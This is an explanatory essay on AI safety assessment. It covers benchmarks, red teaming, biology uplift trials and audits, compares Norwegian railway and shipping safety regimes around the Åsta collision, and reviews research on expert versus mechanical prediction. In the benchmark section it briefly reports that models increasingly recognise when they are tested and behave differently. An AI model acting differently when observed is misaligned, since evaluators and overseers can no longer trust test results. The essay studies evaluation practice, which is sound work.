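# Domain specialists and standardised evaluation in AI safety assessment

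## Who assesses AI systems, and by what methods

AI safety assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the system's safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models before release. Government institutes, non-profit organisations and consulting firms also test them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This example comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international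 organisations.

Some AI safety assessment uses standardised evaluation, a fixed procedure that should give the same result whoever runs it. Other assessment depends on the judgement of specialists in fields such as virology, medicine or network security. The two approaches can support each other, but they can also compete, because there is less reason to consult a specialist when anyone trained in the procedure can run it.

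### Three kinds of knowledge

A domain specialist is an expert in the field where harm could occur. A practitioner knows the AI system from operating or working with it day to day. An evaluation specialist is an expert in designing, running and interpreting tests of AI systems. One person can fill more than one of these roles, but each involves a different kind of knowledge, and assessing whether an AI model helps someone make a dangerous virus requires all three.

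Virologists know which laboratory steps beginners get wrong and what a wrong answer looks like, so experts like them write the questions for tests of laboratory knowledge such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Models do very well on questions of this kind. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Such a result does not by itself show that a novice with o3 is nearly as dangerous as a virologist.

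Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that inference in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Roughly half had only the internet. The other half also had large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). A panel of subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had forecast 27% with LLMs and 12% without. Because the panel mixed the two groups, the error cannot be attributed to the specialists alone. But the researchers note that the work proved much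 harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested, while cell culture, which they had expected to be hard because students usually learn it from a mentor, proved easier. Specialists learned these skills long ago and may find it difficult to imagine how a beginner would experience the task.

The practitioners in the trial were the participants who used LLMs at the bench, and their chat logs contain detail that exam questions leave out. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. However, practitioners cannot see how their work would have gone without the model. Over the eight weeks, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models had helped them, while those without became more convinced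 that the models would have helped. Yet the group with LLMs succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

Evaluation specialists supply that missing comparison. In this trial they assigned people to groups at random, concealed each sample's group from the staff who judged it, and registered the main outcome in advance. But their training does not equip them to judge whether they are measuring what matters. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the workflow into separate tasks, so the trial cannot show whether a novice could carry out a whole project. They also had to lower the success threshold for virus production after the study had ended, though before they knew which group was which, because the original threshold did not fit the materials they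 had provided. Statistical training does not equip anyone to set that threshold. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the design and authorised publication.

### Four methods

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as measuring or characterising a property of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. It defines verification as checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Assessment covers both. Most assessments of AI systems use one or more of four methods.

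A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The evaluator gives the tasks to a model and uses the rule to produce a score that can be compared with other models' scores. The person running the test therefore has very little to decide. The people who choose the tasks and correct answers, and those who interpret the score, make most of the judgements. Bengio and colleagues find benchmarks useful for comparing systems but list several weaknesses. Many have poor construct validity, which means they don't measure well what they are said to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark can no longer be used to tell them apart. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A good score may not carry over to real use either. In one study that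 Bengio and colleagues cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

In red teaming, people (or other AI systems) deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. They are given access to the system, some instructions and a limited amount of time, and they produce a collection of failures and the inputs that caused them. The assessor decides almost everything else. Bengio and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage over benchmarks, since a red team can adapt its attacks to the system and domain specialists can probe the risks they know best. This freedom also makes the results hard to reproduce, because they depend on who is on the team, what instructions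 they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about penetration testing, the older practice of hiring experts to break into a computer network. An easy break-in shows that the defences are poor, but a failed attempt does not show that a better-resourced attacker would fail.

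An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. It yields a difference between groups with a margin of error, which can be wide. When Hong and colleagues pooled their data after the fact, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). Assessors use most of their judgement in designing the trial, when they choose the participants, the task, the comparison group and the criteria for success. Decisions after the trial starts should follow a plan written in advance.

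Such trials are rare in biology, partly because a realistic one could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues describe the findings so far as mixed, with one study reporting substantial help to novices and earlier ones reporting little or none. Some trials involve no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding tasks from eight biology benchmarks. This design is cheaper but cannot test practical laboratory skills. Results also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, so their trial is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

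In an audit, someone other than those responsible for a system or organisation checks it against stated criteria. Audits examine a wider range of evidence than the other methods. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of leading AI companies examine the model, training records, security practices and minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. The auditors would then report a conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues suggest four levels of assurance, of which the first corresponds to the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible. Although the criteria are fixed, auditors must judge whether the evidence meets them, and the proposal would leave them free to choose their methods and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

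### The assessors in late 2026

Most testing still happens inside AI companies. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and that Google uses automated tests alongside specialist red teams. Internal teams see models early enough to change them during training, but they work for the company that wants to release the product.

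The best-known government institutes are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Individual US states have also started to act. In November 2026, New York launched a centre at SUNY Binghamton to test the most capable systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*).

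Outside government, a few dozen organisations worldwide assess AI systems, according to an estimate quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Many are non-profits that specialise. For example, SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that until recently these groups mostly tested models from the outside and shortly before release. This is beginning to change. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire some of the internal access that its own researchers have, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

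Commercial auditors are newer to the field. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first such arrangement. More such work is likely. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a report by the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 have promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

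Standards bodies set the terms on which others test AI systems, and some, now including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also run tests themselves. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides. Evaluators have an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest.

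### Formal and epistemic authority

People asked to assess an AI system do not necessarily have a say in what happens next. Formal authority is the right to decide or to stop something, such as the release of a model, while epistemic authority is having one's judgement believed. A respected virologist may have epistemic authority without any formal authority, and a compliance officer may have formal authority but little epistemic authority.

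Developers hold most of the formal authority. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators mostly have to rely on persuasion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators working inside a company may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions.

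Expertise and a formal role do not ensure that assessors' safety concerns are acted on. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees who knew the aircraft and were meant to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. When technical experts did raise concerns, managers often overruled them.

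A change in how AI systems are assessed can also increase formal authority while weakening the authority that comes from trust or expertise. Staff at CAISSI now report informally to an office of the White House, two former officials told AP. Supporters of the change argue that it could bring the centre prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. If both are right, the centre would have more power to act, but fewer people would trust what it published. Standardised evaluation can similarly reduce the influence of specialists. If a rule required extra safeguards whenever a model passed a certain score on a biology benchmark, the score would have formal force, whoever ran the test. A virologist who thought the benchmark missed the real danger would be no less expert than before, but would have no way to object under the rule.

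### Why organisations want standardised results

The simplest reason to standardise evaluations is to make their results comparable. A hospital choosing between two models, or an insurer pricing the risk of one, needs results from the same procedure. Brundage and colleagues add that without shared assessments it is hard to compare safety practices across companies, so a weakness common to the whole industry may go unnoticed until something fails.

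Organisations also want repeatable results, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the model rather than a change of assessor. A fixed test does not guarantee this. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator.

A standard procedure leaves a record that outsiders can check if someone publishes it. Developers report their tests in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its risks and safeguards, but their contents vary greatly between companies and even within one. Governments are sometimes no more open. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 and had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

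Financial auditing has pursued all three aims for much longer, and its experience suggests that they can have drawbacks. The US board that inspects auditors has repeatedly criticised firms for a box-checking approach that risks missing systemic problems. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI audits should combine standard evidence requirements with professional judgement, but this conclusion does not specify whose judgement to use.

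## How generic safety management displaced specialists in Norwegian railways and shipping

Until the 1990s, people who knew trains or ships largely decided what was safe in Norwegian railways and shipping. Regulators then began to require safety management systems, which are documented procedures for finding, assessing and controlling risks. An auditor can check such a system in much the same way in any industry. In *When safety science meets the practitioners*, Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen (2014) studied how this change affected specialists' influence. They propose that general knowledge about safety can add to what specialists know, but can also make that knowledge seem irrelevant and leave specialists with less say than before.

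The researchers combined two cases. For the railways, they wrote a history of about twenty years of change, using a published history of Norwegian railways, safety rules, accident reports and interviews. For shipping, they drew on two research projects with about 80 interviews with seafarers on passenger boats and cargo ships and about 300 hours of observation on cargo ships. They also interviewed managers, interest organisations and authorities, but analysed only the interviews that dealt directly with their topic. They reasoned abductively, starting with a possible pattern and asking whether it would explain what they saw. This design can show how specialists might lose influence, but not how often they do.

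In both industries the newcomers were safety professionals trained in general risk management. Their position resembled that of evaluation specialists in AI. The railway's traffic safety experts were domain specialists, while train crews and seafarers were practitioners.

### Railway safety before 1993

Norwegian State Railways (NSB) owned the tracks, ran the trains and regulated its own traffic safety. Its safety knowledge was almost entirely about railways. Almklov and colleagues cite a book manuscript that the head of NSB's safety office wrote between 1957 and 1961, which has chapters on signals, shunting and the make-up of trains and includes the maxim "No safety without a clear track." Employees had to master the traffic safety rules before they could become drivers, traffic controllers or dispatchers, so knowing the rules gave them status. The rules had grown out of practice and past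 accidents and had become rather complex.

In its heyday the safety office was powerful, and its head reported directly to the managing director. But by about 1990 the head of safety formally sat under the director of passenger traffic, according to *Sikkerhet på skinner?* (Rosness, 2008), a SINTEF history of Norwegian rail safety by one of the three researchers. He was so widely respected that his views on safety counted for far more than his position implied. He therefore had much more epistemic than formal authority, and his influence depended on managers continuing to defer to him.

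One weakness of the old arrangement was that NSB investigated its own accidents. After two trains collided at Tretten in 1975, killing 27 people, NSB's internal commission concluded that one train had passed a red signal, but it didn't discuss possible underlying causes. It did identify the remedy, a system that automatically brakes a train when it passes a stop signal. NSB began installing this system, automatic train control (ATC), in 1980.

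### The new director and the new regulator

From 1992, Norwegian law required most businesses on land to practise internal control. Each employer had to set up its own systems for managing health, safety and the environment (HSE), and inspectors mainly checked that the systems existed and worked. In 1993 NSB responded by appointing an HSE director, who had no railway background, and placing the safety office under him. Almklov and colleagues describe this as a two-level drop in which the head of safety lost his direct line to the managing director. If Rosness's earlier account is right, the head of safety may already have lost the formal line, and in 1993 he mainly lost standing.

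In October that year a runaway locomotive hit a local train at Nordstrand, killing five people. The HSE director then wrote a memo criticising NSB's safety culture as technologically conservative, weakly rooted in management systems and dependent on a very large set of rules, some of which needed updating. He also blamed NSB's rapid reorganisation, which the head of safety could hardly have controlled. He hired SINTEF to analyse the collision instead of relying on the in-house accident commission.

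Almklov and colleagues interpret the memo as a direct attack on the old regime, but the HSE director also had a good reason for going outside the organisation. Rosness reports that the director objected in principle to the head of safety leading the in-house commission, because an accident inquiry might have to examine whether the safety office was partly responsible.

In 1996 the government split the railway into three bodies. NSB continued to run trains, a new National Rail Administration took over the tracks, and a new Railway Inspectorate became the regulator. The Inspectorate initially hired only two people with a background in railway safety. Its first two managing directors, and many of their staff, came from safety work in the petroleum industry. They chose to audit the companies' safety systems instead of setting technical requirements and checking that they were met. After one of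 two major audits in 1998 and 1999, the Inspectorate concluded that the Rail Administration had no visible safety management system.

The vocabulary of safety changed too. Almklov and colleagues quote an official description of safety management as an organisational process running from strategic goals to the evaluation of results. They point out that it would apply equally well to an oil platform if "petroleum activities" replaced "railway activities". The description does not mention signals or shunting, although running trains safely still required knowledge of both.

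### The warnings about the Røros line

The Røros line is a single-track railway in eastern Norway, so trains travelling in opposite directions have to pass each other at stations. By December 1994 the state railway, NSB, had installed remote control between Hamar and Røros. A controller in Hamar could now set the signals, and the stations no longer had dispatchers. Automatic train control (ATC) was supposed to follow. In 1990 the consulting company DNV had reviewed railway safety for the transport ministry and recommended ATC on every remotely controlled line by 1995. NSB agreed and included the Røros line in its plans for installing ATC.

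The plans slipped, and the money went to projects connected with a new railway to Oslo's airport at Gardermoen. The official inquiry's full report, *Åsta-ulykken, 4. januar 2000* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 2000), describes what happened next. According to the minutes, the head of safety, Harald Dammen, raised the missing ATC at senior management meetings on 23 October and 18 December 1995, which both the chief executive and the infrastructure director attended. In October 1996 Dammen sent the infrastructure director a memo that named the Røros line, but nothing happened. In October 1997 the safety office, by then part of the Rail Administration, sent a second memo to the same man, now railway director, with the first attached. The official who drafted the second memo later explained that Røros was the only line where safety was so poor.

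The commission of inquiry found no record that senior managers had discussed the 1996 memo. The former chief executive could not remember receiving it and said he had believed the line was safe. Another manager testified that the leadership had thought railway safety was generally high and had therefore treated ATC as an improvement rather than a necessity.

On 4 January 2000 a northbound train left Rudstad station three minutes early, while a southbound train was approaching on the same track. According to the English *Summary* published by the Norwegian government, the controller in Hamar was also responsible for a busier line and wasn't watching the screen for the Røros line. No alarm sounded, and the only warning was a line of red text, 16 millimetres high, at the bottom of the screen. He noticed it about four minutes later, but the trains had no train radios and he couldn't find their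 mobile phone numbers. They collided at Åsta, and 19 of the 86 people on board died in the crash and the fire.

The commission could not determine whether the northbound driver had passed a red signal or the signalling system had failed. If the signal was red and the equipment was working normally, ATC would have stopped the train.

It is unclear whether the 1993 reorganisation contributed to the deaths. Almklov and colleagues say only that it is conceivable that Dammen would have had more success with his earlier authority. He raised the danger twice in front of the chief executive, according to the minutes of the 1995 meetings, which suggests that he could reach senior managers but could not make them respond. A loss of standing could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that managers had committed the money elsewhere. Nobody can tell whether a head of safety with a direct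 reporting line would have persuaded them.

The evidence that the specialists noticed the danger is stronger. The commission concluded that the safety office appeared to be the only body that had reacted to the further delays. The new Railway Inspectorate knew that the line lacked ATC, but it set no special conditions for running trains there when the Rail Administration introduced a new departure procedure in 1997. Under that procedure, only the driver checked the signal before the train left a station.

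### Railway experts rewrite the method

The collision strengthened the new approach. The Rail Administration had already hired two consultants to write a safety management system, and it published the resulting Safety Handbook in 2000. Most of the handbook's requirements prescribed procedures, such as a risk analysis before any technical or organisational change, while others set levels of acceptable risk. In October 2000 the Rail Administration also created a central safety management function, partly to meet the commission's recommendations, according to an audit report by Statens jernbanetilsyn, the Railway Inspectorate.

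Almklov and colleagues found that some of this work was useful. The Rail Administration analysed the risks on every section of track. In several cases the analyses led managers to clarify who was responsible for what before they reorganised, or to change the layout of a new station. But technical specialists, such as those in maintenance, found the system too abstract to guide their daily work. They tried to comply with the handbook but continued to rely on their own expertise.

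In January 2000, the Rail Administration started revising its traffic safety rules. A project group was meant to derive the new rules from the top down, starting from an analysis of risk. The group tried this method and decided it wasn't viable. Its members didn't fully trust the method to produce rules that would keep traffic adequately safe.

They therefore reversed the procedure, an approach that the researcher Helene Blakstad has called "reverse invention". They first drafted modified rules from the existing ones and their own knowledge of railways. They then used risk analysis to check this specialist work rather than replace it, applying it repeatedly to explore points that worried them, check the quality of the drafts and find dangers that a change might introduce. Almklov and colleagues don't report whether the new rules reduced accidents, so the episode shows that combining specialist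 knowledge with risk analysis was workable, but not that it was safer than the alternatives.

### Paperwork at sea

Shipping had less room for such adjustments because most of its rules are international. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the ISM code in the 1990s, and by 2002 it applied to almost all international shipping. The code requires shipping companies to set up a safety management system for their organisation and for each vessel. An outside body then certifies the system and audits it every two and a half to three years.

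Many of the companies in the study were small. Some ran sand boats, which carry sand or gravel short distances along the coast with a crew of a few people. An employee of a maritime interest organisation complained that these boats had to follow the same regulations as oil tankers. The master of a passenger vessel recalled that he and a consultant had tried to write the smallest and clearest safety management system they could, which came to about 43 pages. It had since grown so much that he no longer knew how long it was.

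Several people told the researchers that paperwork had become a danger because it took time and attention away from the ship. Some also thought that seafarers' judgement counted for less. Almklov and colleagues cite an earlier study of offshore supply vessels by Stian Antonsen, in which a seafarer said that the expression "good seamanship" was disappearing because everything had to be on a list. In this account, a seafarer's knowledge counted only if someone could write it down as a procedure, which would be difficult for skills that seafarers cannot easily describe, such as sensing how a particular ship will behave.

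Companies often couldn't write the required system themselves, so they hired consultants. The Norwegian authorities had delegated the certification and auditing of shipping companies to five firms, which also sold advice on developing safety management systems. The same kind of firm could therefore help a company interpret the code and judge whether companies complied with it. Almklov and colleagues are concerned that consultants also have an interest in being hired again, and perhaps in using a generic system that needs little adaptation to each ship, though they don't accuse the consultants of bad faith. A small shipowner who doesn't know what the code requires would have trouble noticing if these interests affected the advice.

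The shipping case relies on a narrower set of voices than the study's total of 80 interviews suggests. Of the nine interview passages quoted at length, seven come from people at maritime interest organisations and two from ships' masters. Interest organisations represent companies that pay for compliance, so they have a reason to describe regulation as excessive. The researchers say that the quotations illustrate insights from all their interviews and observations, and they call the accounts signs of a power struggle, not an unbiased description of it. They don't report how many of the seafarers held the opposite view.

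### How specialists lose influence

Almklov and colleagues explain the two cases using the work of the Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten, who argued that people can use information only if they have suitable concepts for processing it. A model monopoly arises when the boundaries of a discussion leave only one party with a rich set of relevant concepts. The other party may know a great deal about the matter and still be unable to use that knowledge in an argument. For example, a train dispatcher who thinks in terms of signals and crossings would struggle to object to a document about risk acceptance criteria.

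In Bråten's view, teaching the weaker party the dominant concepts can preserve or widen the gap, because people who adopt the concepts also tend to accept the perspective behind them as the only valid one. The stronger party also loses the ability to see the situation in any other way. Bråten suggests breaking the monopoly by changing the subject of the discussion, bringing in competing sources of knowledge, or developing knowledge on the weaker party's own terms. The railway's rule revision resembles the last of these.

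Specialists can also hold a model monopoly. Almklov and colleagues themselves say that specialist knowledge previously dominated both industries. At NSB, the head of safety led the inquiries into accidents that his own office might have helped to cause. In Bråten's terms, the HSE director brought in a competing source of knowledge by hiring SINTEF. The 1993 change may therefore have ended a specialist monopoly before it helped to create a generalist one.

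Almklov and colleagues draw on two scholars of numbers and auditing to explain why managers and regulators would prefer the generic concepts. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter describes "mechanical objectivity", which comes from following fixed rules of measurement and leaving out personal judgement. Managers can use standard measures to compare places they have never visited and to defend decisions without asking anyone to trust a particular expert. But these comparisons tend to leave out facts that don't fit the standard categories.

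Michael Power, a scholar of accounting and author of *The Audit Society*, argues that organisations reshape their work around such measures partly because they face strong pressure to make their risk management auditable. An outside auditor often can't judge whether a crew handles a ship well, but can check whether the company has a procedure and a record that someone followed it. Safety work then has to produce these records, and outside regulation focuses mainly on the management system instead of the work. Organisations may begin to manage for the audit, complying on paper while the work continues as before.

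Together these ideas form a plausible sequence. Regulators and managers want safety work that they can compare and check, so they adopt a generic vocabulary, and companies hire people who are fluent in it. Specialists then report to decision-makers through these new staff or consultants, and have to put a concern into the new vocabulary or leave it out.

The Norwegian evidence fits this sequence but does not isolate its cause. From the late 1980s NSB was replacing managers who had risen through the railway with people trained in business administration, and it relied heavily on consultants. Rosness reports that consultants held four of its director posts in the early 1990s, and that from 1997 nobody in top management had a railway background. Safety specialists might have lost influence in such a company even without a safety management system. Almklov and colleagues acknowledge part of this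 by attributing the loss to a combination of new regulations, wider social trends and intermediaries, as well as safety science.

### The inquiry's opposite conclusion

The commission that investigated the Åsta collision blamed too little safety management. It found that the Rail Administration had no systematic way of noticing and assessing changes that affected safety. Over several years, managers had introduced remote control, removed station staff, dropped crossing plans, changed the departure procedure and postponed automatic train control. They had not analysed the risk of the individual changes or of the line as a whole.

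A basic principle of safety engineering is that no single fault should be enough to cause a disaster. After the collision, the Rail Administration mapped the safety barriers on each railway line and found that Røros was the only remotely controlled line with just one. The commission argued that even a simple overview like this, made earlier, would probably have prompted someone to ask what could compensate for the missing barriers. People in the safety office had known about the danger since at least 1995, and a required risk analysis might have forced managers to respond.

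Almklov and colleagues offer a general argument against explanations like this. Any accident will appear to confirm a theory that companies should detect and control every significant hazard, because an accident always means that someone missed a hazard or failed to control it. A weak version of the commission's conclusion would be open to this objection, but the commission also made specific claims that could have proved false, such as that nobody had analysed the risk of postponing ATC. The memos do not refute that claim, since Dammen's office had warned of the danger but had no procedure that obliged managers to assess it.

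Who conducts an inquiry can also affect which explanation prevails. Dekker and Nyce argue in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (2013) that safety researchers have paid too little attention to power. They describe Robert Gephart's research on two environmental disasters, in which government, industry and critics gave competing accounts. Gephart concluded that the account backed by the most powerful interests and the most resources generally prevails.

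Three of the six members of the Åsta commission worked for SINTEF or DNV, which had previously reviewed railway safety in Norway. People from such organisations might be expected to find a lack of systematic risk analysis. Their affiliation doesn't make their conclusion wrong, and the same concern applies to the other side, since Rosness wrote his history for SINTEF and co-wrote the study that questions the new approach.

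The commission's recommendations were also closer to the specialists' view than its main conclusion suggests. It wanted a safety manager with a direct line to top management, which would restore something like the head of safety's former position. It recommended that the Railway Inspectorate hire more people with experience of running railways. In the full report, the commission called for a balance between the old rules and risk analysis, and advised the Rail Administration to rely primarily on its own operating experience during the transition. The commission therefore disagrees with Almklov and colleagues much more about what went wrong before the collision than about what a good system would contain.

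### Whether the change made transport safer

Almklov and colleagues did not try to measure the combined effect of the new systems on safety. They accept that the systems may have improved risk management considerably while making organisations less attentive to specialists' warnings. The available figures don't show the overall effect. Reports of unwanted incidents at NSB rose from a few hundred to almost 5,000 a year after it introduced a new reporting system. Rosness attributes the increase to better reporting, not to more incidents. More reports could help managers find recurring faults, but the number alone does not show that they did.

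NSB's leaders had also drawn false reassurance from accident statistics. Deaths on Norwegian railways fell steadily until the second half of the 1990s, and according to Rosness the leaders came to believe that safety was under control. They turned their attention to punctuality, customers and costs. The national trend was little help in identifying an individual line with only one safety barrier. A specialist or a line-by-line risk analysis could have supplied that detail.

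Almklov and colleagues also accept that dedicated people can often make standardised systems useful, and refer to research by Trond Kongsvik, Kristine Størkersen and Stian Antonsen on regulation and safety culture in the maritime industry. For example, one maritime interest organisation they interviewed had set up a unit to help its members turn the ISM code into simple internal procedures. One of its representatives said the code itself was very simple once people got to know it. If so, the manuals grew partly because of how companies, consultants and auditors applied the code.

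Safety researchers have long disagreed about how much freedom local experts should have to adapt a standard. Haavik (2021) reviews three schools of thought in *Debates and politics in safety science*. Normal Accident Theory holds that systems in which faults spread quickly need central control, that systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways need local control, and that systems with both properties cannot be run safely in the long term. Researchers who study High Reliability Organisations, which perform well in accident-prone industries, reply that these organisations set the principles for decisions centrally but leave the decisions themselves to people on the spot. The third school, Resilience Engineering, emphasises that people keep systems safe by adapting to conditions that no procedure covers.

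The railway project group had the freedom that the second and third schools recommend. Its members could test the prescribed method, reject most of it and keep the risk analysis they found useful. Small shipowners could simplify their paperwork, but they couldn't reject a mandatory international code or the audits that came with it. Dammen could identify the missing safeguard but had no power to make anyone install it. Dekker and Nyce make a similar criticism of the common remedy of encouraging junior staff to speak up. In surgery, for example, trainees who challenge a senior surgeon still need that surgeon's letter of recommendation.

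## When fixed procedures judge better than experts

On the Røros line, railway specialists warned of a danger that managers did nothing about. An example like this can't show how often specialists are right, because people tend to remember the warnings that came true. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared their accuracy more directly, by giving experts and fixed rules the same cases to judge. The rules usually do at least as well, and often better.

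### Clinical and statistical prediction

In the clinical method of prediction, someone thinks about the facts of a case informally, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical or mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the conclusion. These definitions come from *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Both methods can use the same facts, such as test results or an interviewer's ratings, but they combine them differently.

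Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made the comparison famous in a 1954 monograph that reviewed about 20 studies. The studies compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models at predicting outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians neglected base rates, or how common an outcome is among similar people. A clinician alarmed by an interview with a patient may forget that very few such patients ever become violent.

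This account of Meehl's review comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for experiments on the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein for field studies of skilled decision-makers such as fire commanders. They wrote the article to find out where they disagreed, and were surprised to agree on most points.

The best-known test of Meehl's conclusion is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that the mechanical method was superior in 63 studies, the two methods did about equally well in 65, and the clinicians were superior in 8. The mechanical method clearly outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the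 studies, depending on the analysis.

Experts tied with the mechanical method about as often as they lost to it. A tie is also a reason to use the mechanical method, since it is usually cheaper than an expert and someone with less training can apply it.

Later reviews support a weaker version of the same conclusion. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The advantage may disappear in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded, from a limited number of studies, that such rules are rarely superior to a clinician's judgement. Rules that missed fewer cases of disease generally gave more false alarms.

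### Why a simple rule can win

A rule always gives the same result for the same facts, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. As Kahneman and Klein describe the study, he asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients who already had an independent diagnosis, so he could check the answers.

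Each profile had 11 scores. Goldberg used regression, a method for estimating how strongly each factor affects a result, to work out how much weight each clinician gave to each score. In simplified form, he treated a clinician's judgement as

judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e

where each x is a score, each w is the weight that this clinician tended to give it, and e is everything else, including mood, fatigue and distraction. He then dropped e and applied the weights to new cases. The resulting formula contained nothing about mental illness except what the clinician already believed, but it was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation, which is that e consisted largely of noise.

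Statistical analysis can also detect factors that make an outcome only slightly more likely, which a person would probably not notice even after seeing hundreds of cases.

These findings support standardised evaluation of AI only indirectly. Goldberg could check each formula's results against diagnoses. Nobody can check scores on a biology benchmark against a record of biological attacks to see whether models with higher scores caused more of them. A benchmark is therefore consistent, like Goldberg's formulas, but lacks the check against outcomes that showed they were accurate. Consistency removes noise from its scores, but the benchmark may still measure the wrong thing.

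Kahneman and Klein set demanding conditions for replacing judgement with an algorithm. Its designers need confidence in their list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases. The benefit must justify the cost, and circumstances must be unlikely to change so much that the algorithm becomes obsolete. A test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws could meet most of these conditions for a while. A formula for the probability of an AI catastrophe would fail at least one, because there is no body of similar cases.

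### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein accept that some professionals have remarkable intuition, which they explain as recognition. The expert notices a cue that brings to mind what happened in similar situations, often before the expert can say what the cue was. This recognition can develop only under two conditions.

The environment must be regular enough for the cues to indicate what will happen. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, but no public information reliably predicts the price of an individual share, since the price would already reflect it. The expert must also have had the chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

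An expert's confidence is poor evidence that these conditions are met, because people tend to feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend asking about the environment and the expert's history of learning in it, rather than how certain the expert feels.

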